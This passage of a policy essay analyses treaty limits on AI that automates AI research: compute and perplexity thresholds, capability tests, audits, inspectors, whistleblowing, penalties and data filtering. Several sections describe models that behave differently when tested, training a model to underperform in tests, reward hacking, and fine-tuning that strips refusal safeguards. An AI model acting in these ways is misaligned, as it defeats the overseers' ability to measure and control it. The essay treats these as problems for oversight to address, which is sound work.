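- intelligence, which means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

A developer could train a system that is strong in one of these without permission. A developer training a system strong in two would have to register with a national authority, and one training a system strong in all three would need the authority to approve a safety and security plan before training. Aguirre adds two hard caps, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, and would prohibit anything above either cap until governments agreed to lift it. The running cap equals the peak output of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and addresses part of the problem Caputo describes.

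In early 2025 Aguirre classed GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as expert. Agents that now finish hours of research work alone are plausibly general, autonomous and expert. The approval requirement would therefore apply to most frontier models on sale, which is much broader than MacAskill wants. However, a narrow but autonomous system that designs chips would only need to be registered before training, although chip design is on MacAskill's list of restricted work.

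The scheme would usefully give developers a reason to keep helpful tools passive, since a forecasting system that only answers questions would be in a lower tier than one that acts. But Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and adding a scaffold may be enough to do that. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the others.

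#### Lists of precursor traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Aguirre suggests a similar short list, including systems that replicate themselves, are designed to escape confinement, or can improve themselves autonomously.

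A trait list can apply to small models as well as large ones, but most traits are matters of degree. If "improves itself" means contributing to the next model, a ban would apply to products that millions of people use. If it means doing so with no human involvement, the ban might take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That is close to MacAskill's restricted capability, and the drafters will face the same problem of degree.

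#### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, or two equally likely next words on average.

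Pachocki had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Under the more specific November proposal, companies would commit to a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, the method companies now use for much of their monitoring.

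The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it accounts for better algorithms. If a company finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a third of the FLOP, a compute threshold may no longer apply to it, but a perplexity limit still does. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In another comment reproduced there, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

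Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, his main objection is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

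Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the figure and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test data, that reasoning doesn't show up in the loss, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

An international project could solve the problem of test data by keeping a secret set of texts and running the tests itself. But perplexity still wouldn't distinguish helpful systems from dangerous ones, because a good forecaster needs low perplexity as much as a research agent does. A perplexity limit would therefore still be a blanket restriction, although it uses a better unit of measurement.

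The table applies four of the limits to particular systems. It assumes a training threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| System | Double test | Compute alone | Aguirre's tiers | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous research agent, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Escapes | Escapes | Needs approval before training | Depends on its loss |
| Forecaster that only answers questions, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed if it can't automate AI R&D | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if its loss is low enough |
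| Protein-design model, 10²⁰ FLOP | Escapes | Escapes | No rule for training, possibly a safety case before use | Not applicable |
| Older model that reinforcement learning has made far more capable | Escapes unless total compute passes the threshold | Escapes unless total compute passes the threshold | Depends on its new abilities | Escapes |

Compute and perplexity are best used to decide whom to inspect. Crossing a threshold on either measure should trigger an inspection, but the legal limit should depend on what the model can do in tests. A treaty therefore needs a test of a model's ability to automate AI R&D.

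### Measuring the automation of AI research

To "meaningfully automate" AI research could mean completing research tasks, leading a share of the work, making research go faster or inventing new methods. In 2026, companies and outside researchers tried to measure all four.

Task completion is the simplest to test. Besides the rise to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If the law set the limit at 50%, the same agents could be legal or illegal depending on the mix of tasks. A company near the limit could also lower its score by choosing harder tasks. Inspectors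 would need their own secret set of tasks, with the weight of each task fixed in advance.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research that AI leads. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks of the work under close direction on more than 90% of the research, including the 26% it leads. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research measured.

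The share that AI leads may be a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI takes on a fraction *f* of the researchers' work and makes that part *s* times as fast, and if people's time is the only constraint, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI did the 26% instantly and gave no other help, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI led none of the work but made 90% of it twice as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast. A law that applied only to fully autonomous research would miss most of that speedup.

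METR tried to measure the speed-up directly. Anthropic gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. According to thezvi's summary of the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

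In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. To repeat this test, an inspectorate would need a steady supply of good, unpublished ideas.

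These results are compatible because most research time is spent carrying out ideas, so AI can double the pace of research while people still supply the main ideas. The results also mean that a model could fail a test of invention and still bring an intelligence explosion closer.

Speed is the closest of these measures to what worries MacAskill, but it describes a whole company and can be measured only after a model has been in use for months. Inspectors can run a fixed set of tasks while a model is still being trained. A treaty should therefore base the legal limit on tasks and use measured speed-ups to check, perhaps once a year, whether results on the tasks still predict how much models speed up work inside companies.

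Even careful measurements leave room for dispute. When METR published its findings in November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for automating research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident that the model fell short of the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. An international treaty would cause the same disputes with far more money at stake, so the company that trained a model can't be the one to decide whether it passes.

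### What to do about existing models

On any ordinary reading, AI models that meaningfully automate AI R&D already exist. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI says it has built its "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. A treaty signed today would be too late to prevent the restricted capability, but it could limit how much better AI becomes at research and how intensively companies use it.

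If inspectors applied the draft treaty literally, they would have to refuse almost every new general-purpose model above the threshold, because such a model would probably be at least as good at research as those already in use. That would be the blanket restriction MacAskill set out to avoid.

The drafters could instead measure new models against a reference model, such as the best one in lawful use when the treaty takes effect. Suppose the reference model completes 46% of the inspectors' tasks. The treaty might let companies train models that complete up to 55%, about a fifth more than the reference model. The reference must stay fixed, because if the inspectors replaced it every year with the best permitted model and allowed another fifth, the limit would rise from 55% to 66%, 79% and 95%. Companies could then legally reach almost complete automation of the tasks in four steps.

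Governments could also restrict the use of models for AI research. Kaplan suggests that companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how much compute they devote to AI R&D, according to Engadget, and a treaty could go further by capping the compute for research agents. The cap would cover small models and models trained before the treaty. However, inspectors would need continuous access to company systems and would often struggle to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming. Even so, combining a reference model with a cap on use is more realistic than a rule that assumes the capability does not yet exist.

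### What 10²⁷ FLOP means in practice

A training run exactly at the draft treaty's threshold would take about 690 million chip-hours on H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. This estimate assumes that they achieve 40% of the peak, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour each. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 290,000 chips.

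The efficiencies and prices below are assumptions.

| Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | 560 million | $0.8 billion | 230,000 |
| 40% | $2 | 690 million | $1.4 billion | 290,000 |
| 30% | $3 | 930 million | $2.8 billion | 390,000 |

Developers need fewer chips if they use newer ones. Aguirre's figures imply that an Nvidia B200 costs about $50,000. If each B200 does the work of two and a half H100s in training, a developer needs about 116,000 of them. Those chips cost $5.8 billion to buy but remain useful after the training run. None of these figures includes salaries, failed runs or preliminary experiments.

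The middle estimate is a little above the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026. Perhaps five to ten developers could afford to spend that much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious ones, and Microsoft, Amazon and two or three Chinese companies probably could too. This supports MacAskill's assumption that the rule would affect only a handful of companies.

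However, the threshold is so high that it may miss the models that matter. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far less for many of them. A company could therefore build very capable models at a tenth of the treaty's threshold. Even if the largest Claude models took more, a threshold for AI R&D should start at 10²⁶ FLOP or lower. At the middle estimate, a run of that size costs about $140 million, which many more companies could afford than a run at the treaty's threshold.

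#### How the threshold erodes

Scher and colleagues describe how the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which weakens the threshold. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

| Years after the treaty | FLOP for the same ability | Cost |
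|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | $330 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $77 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | $18 million |

If the threshold stays fixed, a company can legally train an equally capable model without permission a year later. The draft treaty in Forethought's Intelsat plan therefore lets the organisation change the threshold. But if the organisation lowers it threefold every year, by the third year the rule will apply to anyone with $18 million to spend, including many companies and some universities. The organisation will then no longer be able to rely on closely supervising a handful of developers.

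Pilz and colleagues argue that the improvements that let smaller developers catch up also let the largest ones move further ahead, so the largest developers usually discover a new capability first. Inspecting them gives governments some warning of what others will be able to do a year or two later. A threshold of this kind gives governments time to prepare defences, but it can't contain the capability permanently.

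An intelligence explosion would make a compute threshold ineffective. In MacAskill's hypothetical case of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, a run that had needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 10²² FLOP and cost about $14,000 at the middle estimate. If the project's own algorithms leaked, no compute threshold could keep others from using them, so protecting those algorithms is as important as protecting the model weights.

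#### Counting later training

The draft treaty doesn't specify how to count training that happens in stages. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, release the model and then start a separate reinforcement learning run. The developer could also train a small model on data produced by a larger one, a method called distillation.

Aguirre's accounting rules would prevent both. A model's compute total includes fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any other model that supplied data. If a model that took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP supplies training data for one that takes 3 × 10²⁶, the second counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and needs approval. The treaty should adopt this method, but inspectors should also separately record the compute used for discarded trial models, which Aguirre leaves out. Excluding it is sensible when estimating how capable the final model is, but companies learn how to make their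 algorithms more efficient from these trials.

Even full accounting can't detect a large improvement from a small amount of extra training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Whether outsiders could add a restricted ability to a permitted model in this way depends on separability.

### Permits or a plain prohibition

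MacAskill thinks that requiring permits would be more restrictive than a plain prohibition, but that the prohibition would be riskier. A company would get a permit if the project trusted it and it accepted oversight.

Permits are better than a plain prohibition, mainly because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Under a prohibition, a company might train in good faith and discover at the end that it had made an illegal model. Having spent more than a billion dollars, it would have a strong incentive to interpret the test results generously, and someone could steal the weights. With permits, inspectors can set conditions before training starts and intervene partway through. If ten developers each start three large runs a year, the inspectorate has thirty applications a year to review, which is manageable.

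Chips could help enforce a permit. Aguirre describes hardware that performs only a licensed amount of computation and then needs fresh permission. A developer that failed an audit wouldn't get that permission, and the run would stop without a court case. Other features could limit which chips connect to one another, or produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model. Aguirre believes existing chips have the hardware for a first version. More secure versions would need new generations of chips, and for several years developers would still own large numbers of older ones. During that time, inspectors would have to rely more on records and visits.

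### Audits during training

MacAskill suggests that the international project test models at regular intervals during training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out when such tests should happen in a project run by the US government, and the answers apply just as well to inspecting companies. Technical teams would report:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
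- whenever effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, had grown by a set factor;
- whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up beforehand.

Companies already have policies like this. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI tested its models after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. These rules leave long gaps between tests within a single run. If a 100-day run uses compute at a steady rate, a doubling rule produces tests on days 25, 50 and 100, so the last gap is 50 days. With a fourfold rule it is 75 days, and with a sixfold rule it is 83. The permit should also require tests at a fixed interval, perhaps every two weeks, and throughout the later reinforcement learning, when many of the relevant skills develop.

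The auditors also need to know what result would require them to act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and disclose the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to run any particular test. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends naming the abilities and the tests, and setting the level for reporting well below the level for stopping. In the example with a reference model, inspectors might require a report at 50% of the tasks and a halt at 55%.

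The best models may also detect when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase, and Kaplan warns that it already makes the results of alignment tests harder to interpret. If a model behaves differently when tested, an audit could underestimate its research ability. Inspectors should therefore compare test results with records of the model's everyday work, which requires access to the company's systems.

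### Supervisors inside companies

MacAskill proposes that companies employ some supervisors from the international project. Anthropic and OpenAI announced voluntary arrangements with outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

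Under these agreements, leading developers have let outsiders in without a law requiring it, which makes it much harder to argue that companies could never accept them. But the METR staff and the other assessors are there by invitation. They can observe and publish, while a treaty supervisor would also need the power to halt a run and to return even if the company disliked the last report.

METR's earlier study of research speed at Anthropic shows why redactions are a problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder for others to check. He said it did so because the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that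 most influenced its conclusions about risk, and thezvi adds that they included its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

McCandlish's second reason supports keeping the details from the public, but not from the authority that decides on permits. Supervisors should report in full to that authority and publish a redacted version. A bigger problem is that they would work for the international project, which under the Intelsat plan would itself be building AGI through a contractor. They would see the best methods of the project's competitors and could delay those competitors' training runs, so companies would have good reason to refuse supervision. The supervisors should instead belong to a separate inspectorate, with its own budget and a legal duty not to pass technical secrets to the project's developers.

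The amount of work to supervise is also growing quickly. According to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October, eleven times as much as in May. Six people can't read all of that, so they will depend on automated monitoring, usually the company's own. Anthropic has proposed reporting how much agent activity it monitors, how long reviews take and how often it flags a problem. Supervisors could start with these figures, then plant test cases to check whether the monitoring works.

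### Whistleblowers

A company that wanted to hide a prohibited training run would need many engineers to stay silent, and MacAskill relies on this to make violations risky. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for safety concerns that must resolve complaints as well as record them, and a representative who speaks for employees so that they can stay anonymous. Reports of imminent danger need a faster route. In 1959 the US government set up a priority system for urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

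One US whistleblower law applies to reports of a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer who suspects that a model is getting too good at research may not be able to show anything that definite. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. In an international project, the protection also has to cover employees who talk to foreign inspectors, because national secrecy laws might otherwise forbid those conversations.

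Whistleblowing will become less reliable as companies automate their research. If agents design, launch and monitor most experiments, fewer people will know what a training run is for. Permits should require a named person to understand and sign for each large run.

### Penalties and the comparison with fraud

MacAskill thinks companies would have little incentive to cheat, because they could make large profits from permitted AI and the penalties could include jail or a ban on training further models. Suppose a company would gain *G* from an undetected violation, inspectors would detect it with probability *p*, and detection would cost the company *F* and wipe out the gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

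*pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If the gain from breaking the limit is $100 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion to deter a violation. If the chance of detection is 90%, a penalty of about $11 billion is enough. Better detection is therefore a more effective deterrent than heavier fines, and a ban on training or a prison sentence can deter executives when no realistic fine would.

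The calculation fails in the case that worries MacAskill most. If a prohibited model started an intelligence explosion and gave its owner a decisive lead, the owner might be too powerful to punish. A government that secretly backed its own company's violation wouldn't prosecute it either. The treaty has to rely on audits and control of the chips to stop such violators' training runs early.

MacAskill responds to the worry about vague definitions by arguing that automating AI R&D could be illegal even if no law can specify every form of it, as is already the case with financial fraud. The comparison is right about loopholes, because a clever company can work out how to stay just inside an exact rule, while a general standard lets a court look at the purpose of the whole scheme.

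But fraud usually involves deception, and a prosecutor can prove it with documents and witnesses, whereas a company could train a prohibited model without deceiving anybody. Fraud trials also tend to take place years after the event. Courts can still order compensation then, but compensation would be of little use after an intelligence explosion. Financial regulators also rely on detailed accounting standards and compulsory audits, not just a general ban.

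One alternative is strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence. Aguirre would apply it to developers for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and would hold executives personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing in advance that a system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. This would give companies a reason to produce the evidence that inspectors need, but liability works only if there is still someone to sue after the harm occurs.

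The comparison with fraud works much better for lying to inspectors. A treaty could set the capability limit through published tests and require developers to stop a run if the model fails, without charging them for an honest failure. It could reserve prison for people who split a run to stay below the threshold, train a model to do badly in tests, or hide results. Courts already know how to judge that kind of conduct, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what "meaningfully" means.

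## Whether helpful capabilities can be built without restricted ones

A limit on research ability allows helpful AI only if developers can build strong forecasters and negotiators that stay below the limit. That depends on separability, or how far they can develop one capability without also developing another. In Forethought's note, MacAskill hopes for narrow superintelligence in the helpful fields, like that which already exists in chess and Go, but those games had advantages that politics and ethics lack.

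### What made chess and Go separable

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of each game and became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. The rules never changed, and a computer could apply them without error. It could also determine the result of every game without human judgement, so the learning algorithm could immediately favour the kind of play that led to wins. Because the program played both sides, it could always generate more games to learn from.

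The same conditions kept the skill narrow. A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. Nothing in its training concerns chemistry or programming, so it can't help anyone with either, however well it plays.

| | Fixed rules | Instant scoring | Unlimited self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess and Go** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Forecasting** | For deciding who was right, but not for how the world works | No, the score has to wait for the event | No, history happens only once |
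| **Negotiation** | Only in simplified games | Only where each outcome has a stated value | Yes, but against copies of itself |
| **Ethical deliberation** | No | No agreed score exists | It can argue both sides, but nobody can say which side won |

Forecasts can be scored objectively, but only once the outcome is known, which can take 25 years for a question about the next 25 years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a partial substitute used by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, who test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out as often as they like. Developers could also use such games for training, though nobody knows how far skill at predicting Freeciv wars carries over to real wars.

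A negotiation system can practise against itself, but its copies share its blind spots. It needs opponents that behave like people for realistic practice, and simulating people takes broad knowledge. *SimBench* (2025) measured how well language models reproduce human behaviour. Across models, this ability correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, but only at 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. Realistic self-play in negotiation therefore probably requires a general model somewhere in training.

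Ethical deliberation meets none of the three conditions. It is an extreme case of the open-ended tasks on which Kapoor and colleagues think AI is falling behind.

Narrow forecasters exist where records of similar cases are plentiful, as with the weather. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such systems task-specific. Their developers start with a defined task and examples with known answers, and they can test the system on examples they held back. But a foreign ministry mostly asks about events with few precedents, so developers start from a general model trained on a huge range of text. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model remains general-purpose for regulatory purposes even after a developer fine-tunes it to make predictions. An inspector who tests only its forecasting will therefore learn little about what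 else it can do.

### Evidence that capabilities arrive together

The best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on standard questions. According to Alexander, they are usually scaffolds that start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen built around general models. General models without scaffolds are only about six months behind.

A six-month lead is useful but small. In the earlier cyberattack example, the tool would have needed a slightly longer lead to be in use before the attacks. The lead also depends on a general model that somebody else trained. When a better model comes out, the start-ups' forecasts improve, but usually so do the agents that carry out AI research.

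Test scores also tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. Squaring that gives 0.53, so scores on one test typically account for about half of the variation in scores on another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a smaller study that found an average correlation of 0.56. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

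These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The studies mix models of very different sizes, and a developer that spends more on training usually improves all capabilities at once. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also grow together, but neither depends on the other. Commercial developers have strong reasons to train broadly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across hundreds of fields at the same time, with gains in all of them.

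Models of similar size can differ greatly in ability. *Information Capacity* (2025) reports that Google's gemma-3-12B scored 25.7 on a coding test, while three smaller models scored between 57 and 62. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports that ability in most subjects closely followed general ability, but ability in a smaller group of subjects differed from it substantially.

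Models also vary in the ability closest to the one MacAskill would restrict. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* compares the scores of six leading models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored highest on the software engineering test DeepSWE (77.0) but lowest on PostTrain Bench (30.5), which tests how well agents can train other models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4 on DeepSWE but came first on PostTrain Bench with 44.6. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these scores show that a model that is better at programming isn't necessarily better at AI research.

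### What happens when developers remove a capability

The correlations come from models whose developers mostly weren't trying to separate helpful capabilities from restricted ones. Experiments that remove some of the training data provide better evidence, because researchers can compare models that differ only in that data.

#### Knowledge of biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. For some of the models, a filter first searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main dataset. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a small classifier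 to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens from training data, and compared it with removing whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the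 compute. The token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. If better algorithms continue to cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, they will cancel a 30-fold handicap in about three years and a 7,000-fold one in about eight. These estimates assume that developers keep filtering and that the result holds at much larger scales.

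#### Hacking

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a much larger commercial model because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

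The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the released model is still within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's skill at attacking software grew steadily with further training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the general data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both but kept ordinary programming. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from programming itself, since understanding code well enough to repair it is part of what it takes to attack it.

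Moonshot's result may understate what filtering can do. The company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it filtered material only from the later stages of training. Rathi and Radford argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Moonshot might have achieved more by filtering from the start, but that would have meant training a new base model with nearly three trillion parameters.

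It is also unclear how much the cuts reduced the model's general ability. The released model scored 65.7% on a difficult coding test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But ITHome's table has no score for the uncut version, which might have done better.

#### AI research

The three experiments suggest that filtering works well for specialised knowledge and less well for a skill that depends on general ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

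AI research, like hacking, is harder than virology to remove from a model by filtering its training data. It combines programming, statistics and experimental design, which appear throughout the data and which paying customers want. A developer could remove every machine-learning paper, but a model that programs well could still read the papers later. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, models trained on filtered data did well on questions about dangerous biology when given the relevant passage.

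For biology, O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may not matter much, because a person who could connect the model to a search engine could also search without it. That argument doesn't apply to AI research, where most of the information is already public and the danger comes from the amount of work that millions of automated researchers could do with it.

Developers might have more success removing a broader capability, such as coding. A system for forecasting, moral reasoning or negotiation may not need to write software, so they could train it on very little code. The *SimBench* results offer some support for this, since the ability to predict people's behaviour correlated much more strongly with general knowledge than with mathematics. Training on so little code might weaken the system's reasoning, and it couldn't write programs to analyse data. It would also be useless as a coding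 assistant, so a company might not build it without public money.

This is cheap to test. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, so each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. At the middle estimate of training costs given earlier, that would cost about $32,000. Models of that size would be poor forecasters, but even with a hundred times the compute, each would cost only about $3 million. A government could fund several pairs of models that are identical except that one in each pair is trained without code or machine-learning papers, then compare the two on forecasting and research tasks. It should do this before making large-scale permits depend on the answer.

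### Whether third parties could restore the ability

MacAskill's second risk is that someone could fine-tune a prohibited ability into a permitted model. How easy this would be depends mainly on whether the model ever had the ability.

Training a finished model to refuse requests gives little protection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an argument that such training leaves the underlying abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type within a few hundred steps. In their experiments, even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled one of the best safeguards. A company could therefore restore a prohibited ability by accident while adapting a model for ordinary business use.

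Filtered models did much better. The harmless retraining had no effect on their knowledge of biological threats, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million relevant tokens, more than ten times what the other safeguards could withstand. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

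Yet O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much. It is about one eighteen-hundredth of the models' original training data, and the retraining took less than a day on two chips. The researchers expect finding good data to be the harder part, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. All the defences they tried failed when retraining was combined with access to relevant documents.

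For AI research, data would be a much smaller obstacle. Papers and code are freely available, and an agent can get more practice by running experiments. Removal should therefore be less durable for AI research than for biological weapons, even if it works equally well at first.

Publishing the weights makes the problem permanent, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's licence explicitly allows users to modify and fine-tune it. ITHome puts the full weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too much for ordinary home computers. This prevents most individuals from modifying the model, but not the companies and governments that could make serious use of automated AI research.

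### Three possible designs

| Design | What it gives up | Where the restricted ability remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the ability | Programming, and perhaps some reasoning | Possibly nowhere, until someone restores it |
| General model behind a limited service | Users' freedom to run, inspect and adapt the model | With the operator and anyone who steals the weights |
| Scaffold on a model below the compute threshold | Some performance compared with a scaffold on the best model | With anyone who has the underlying model |

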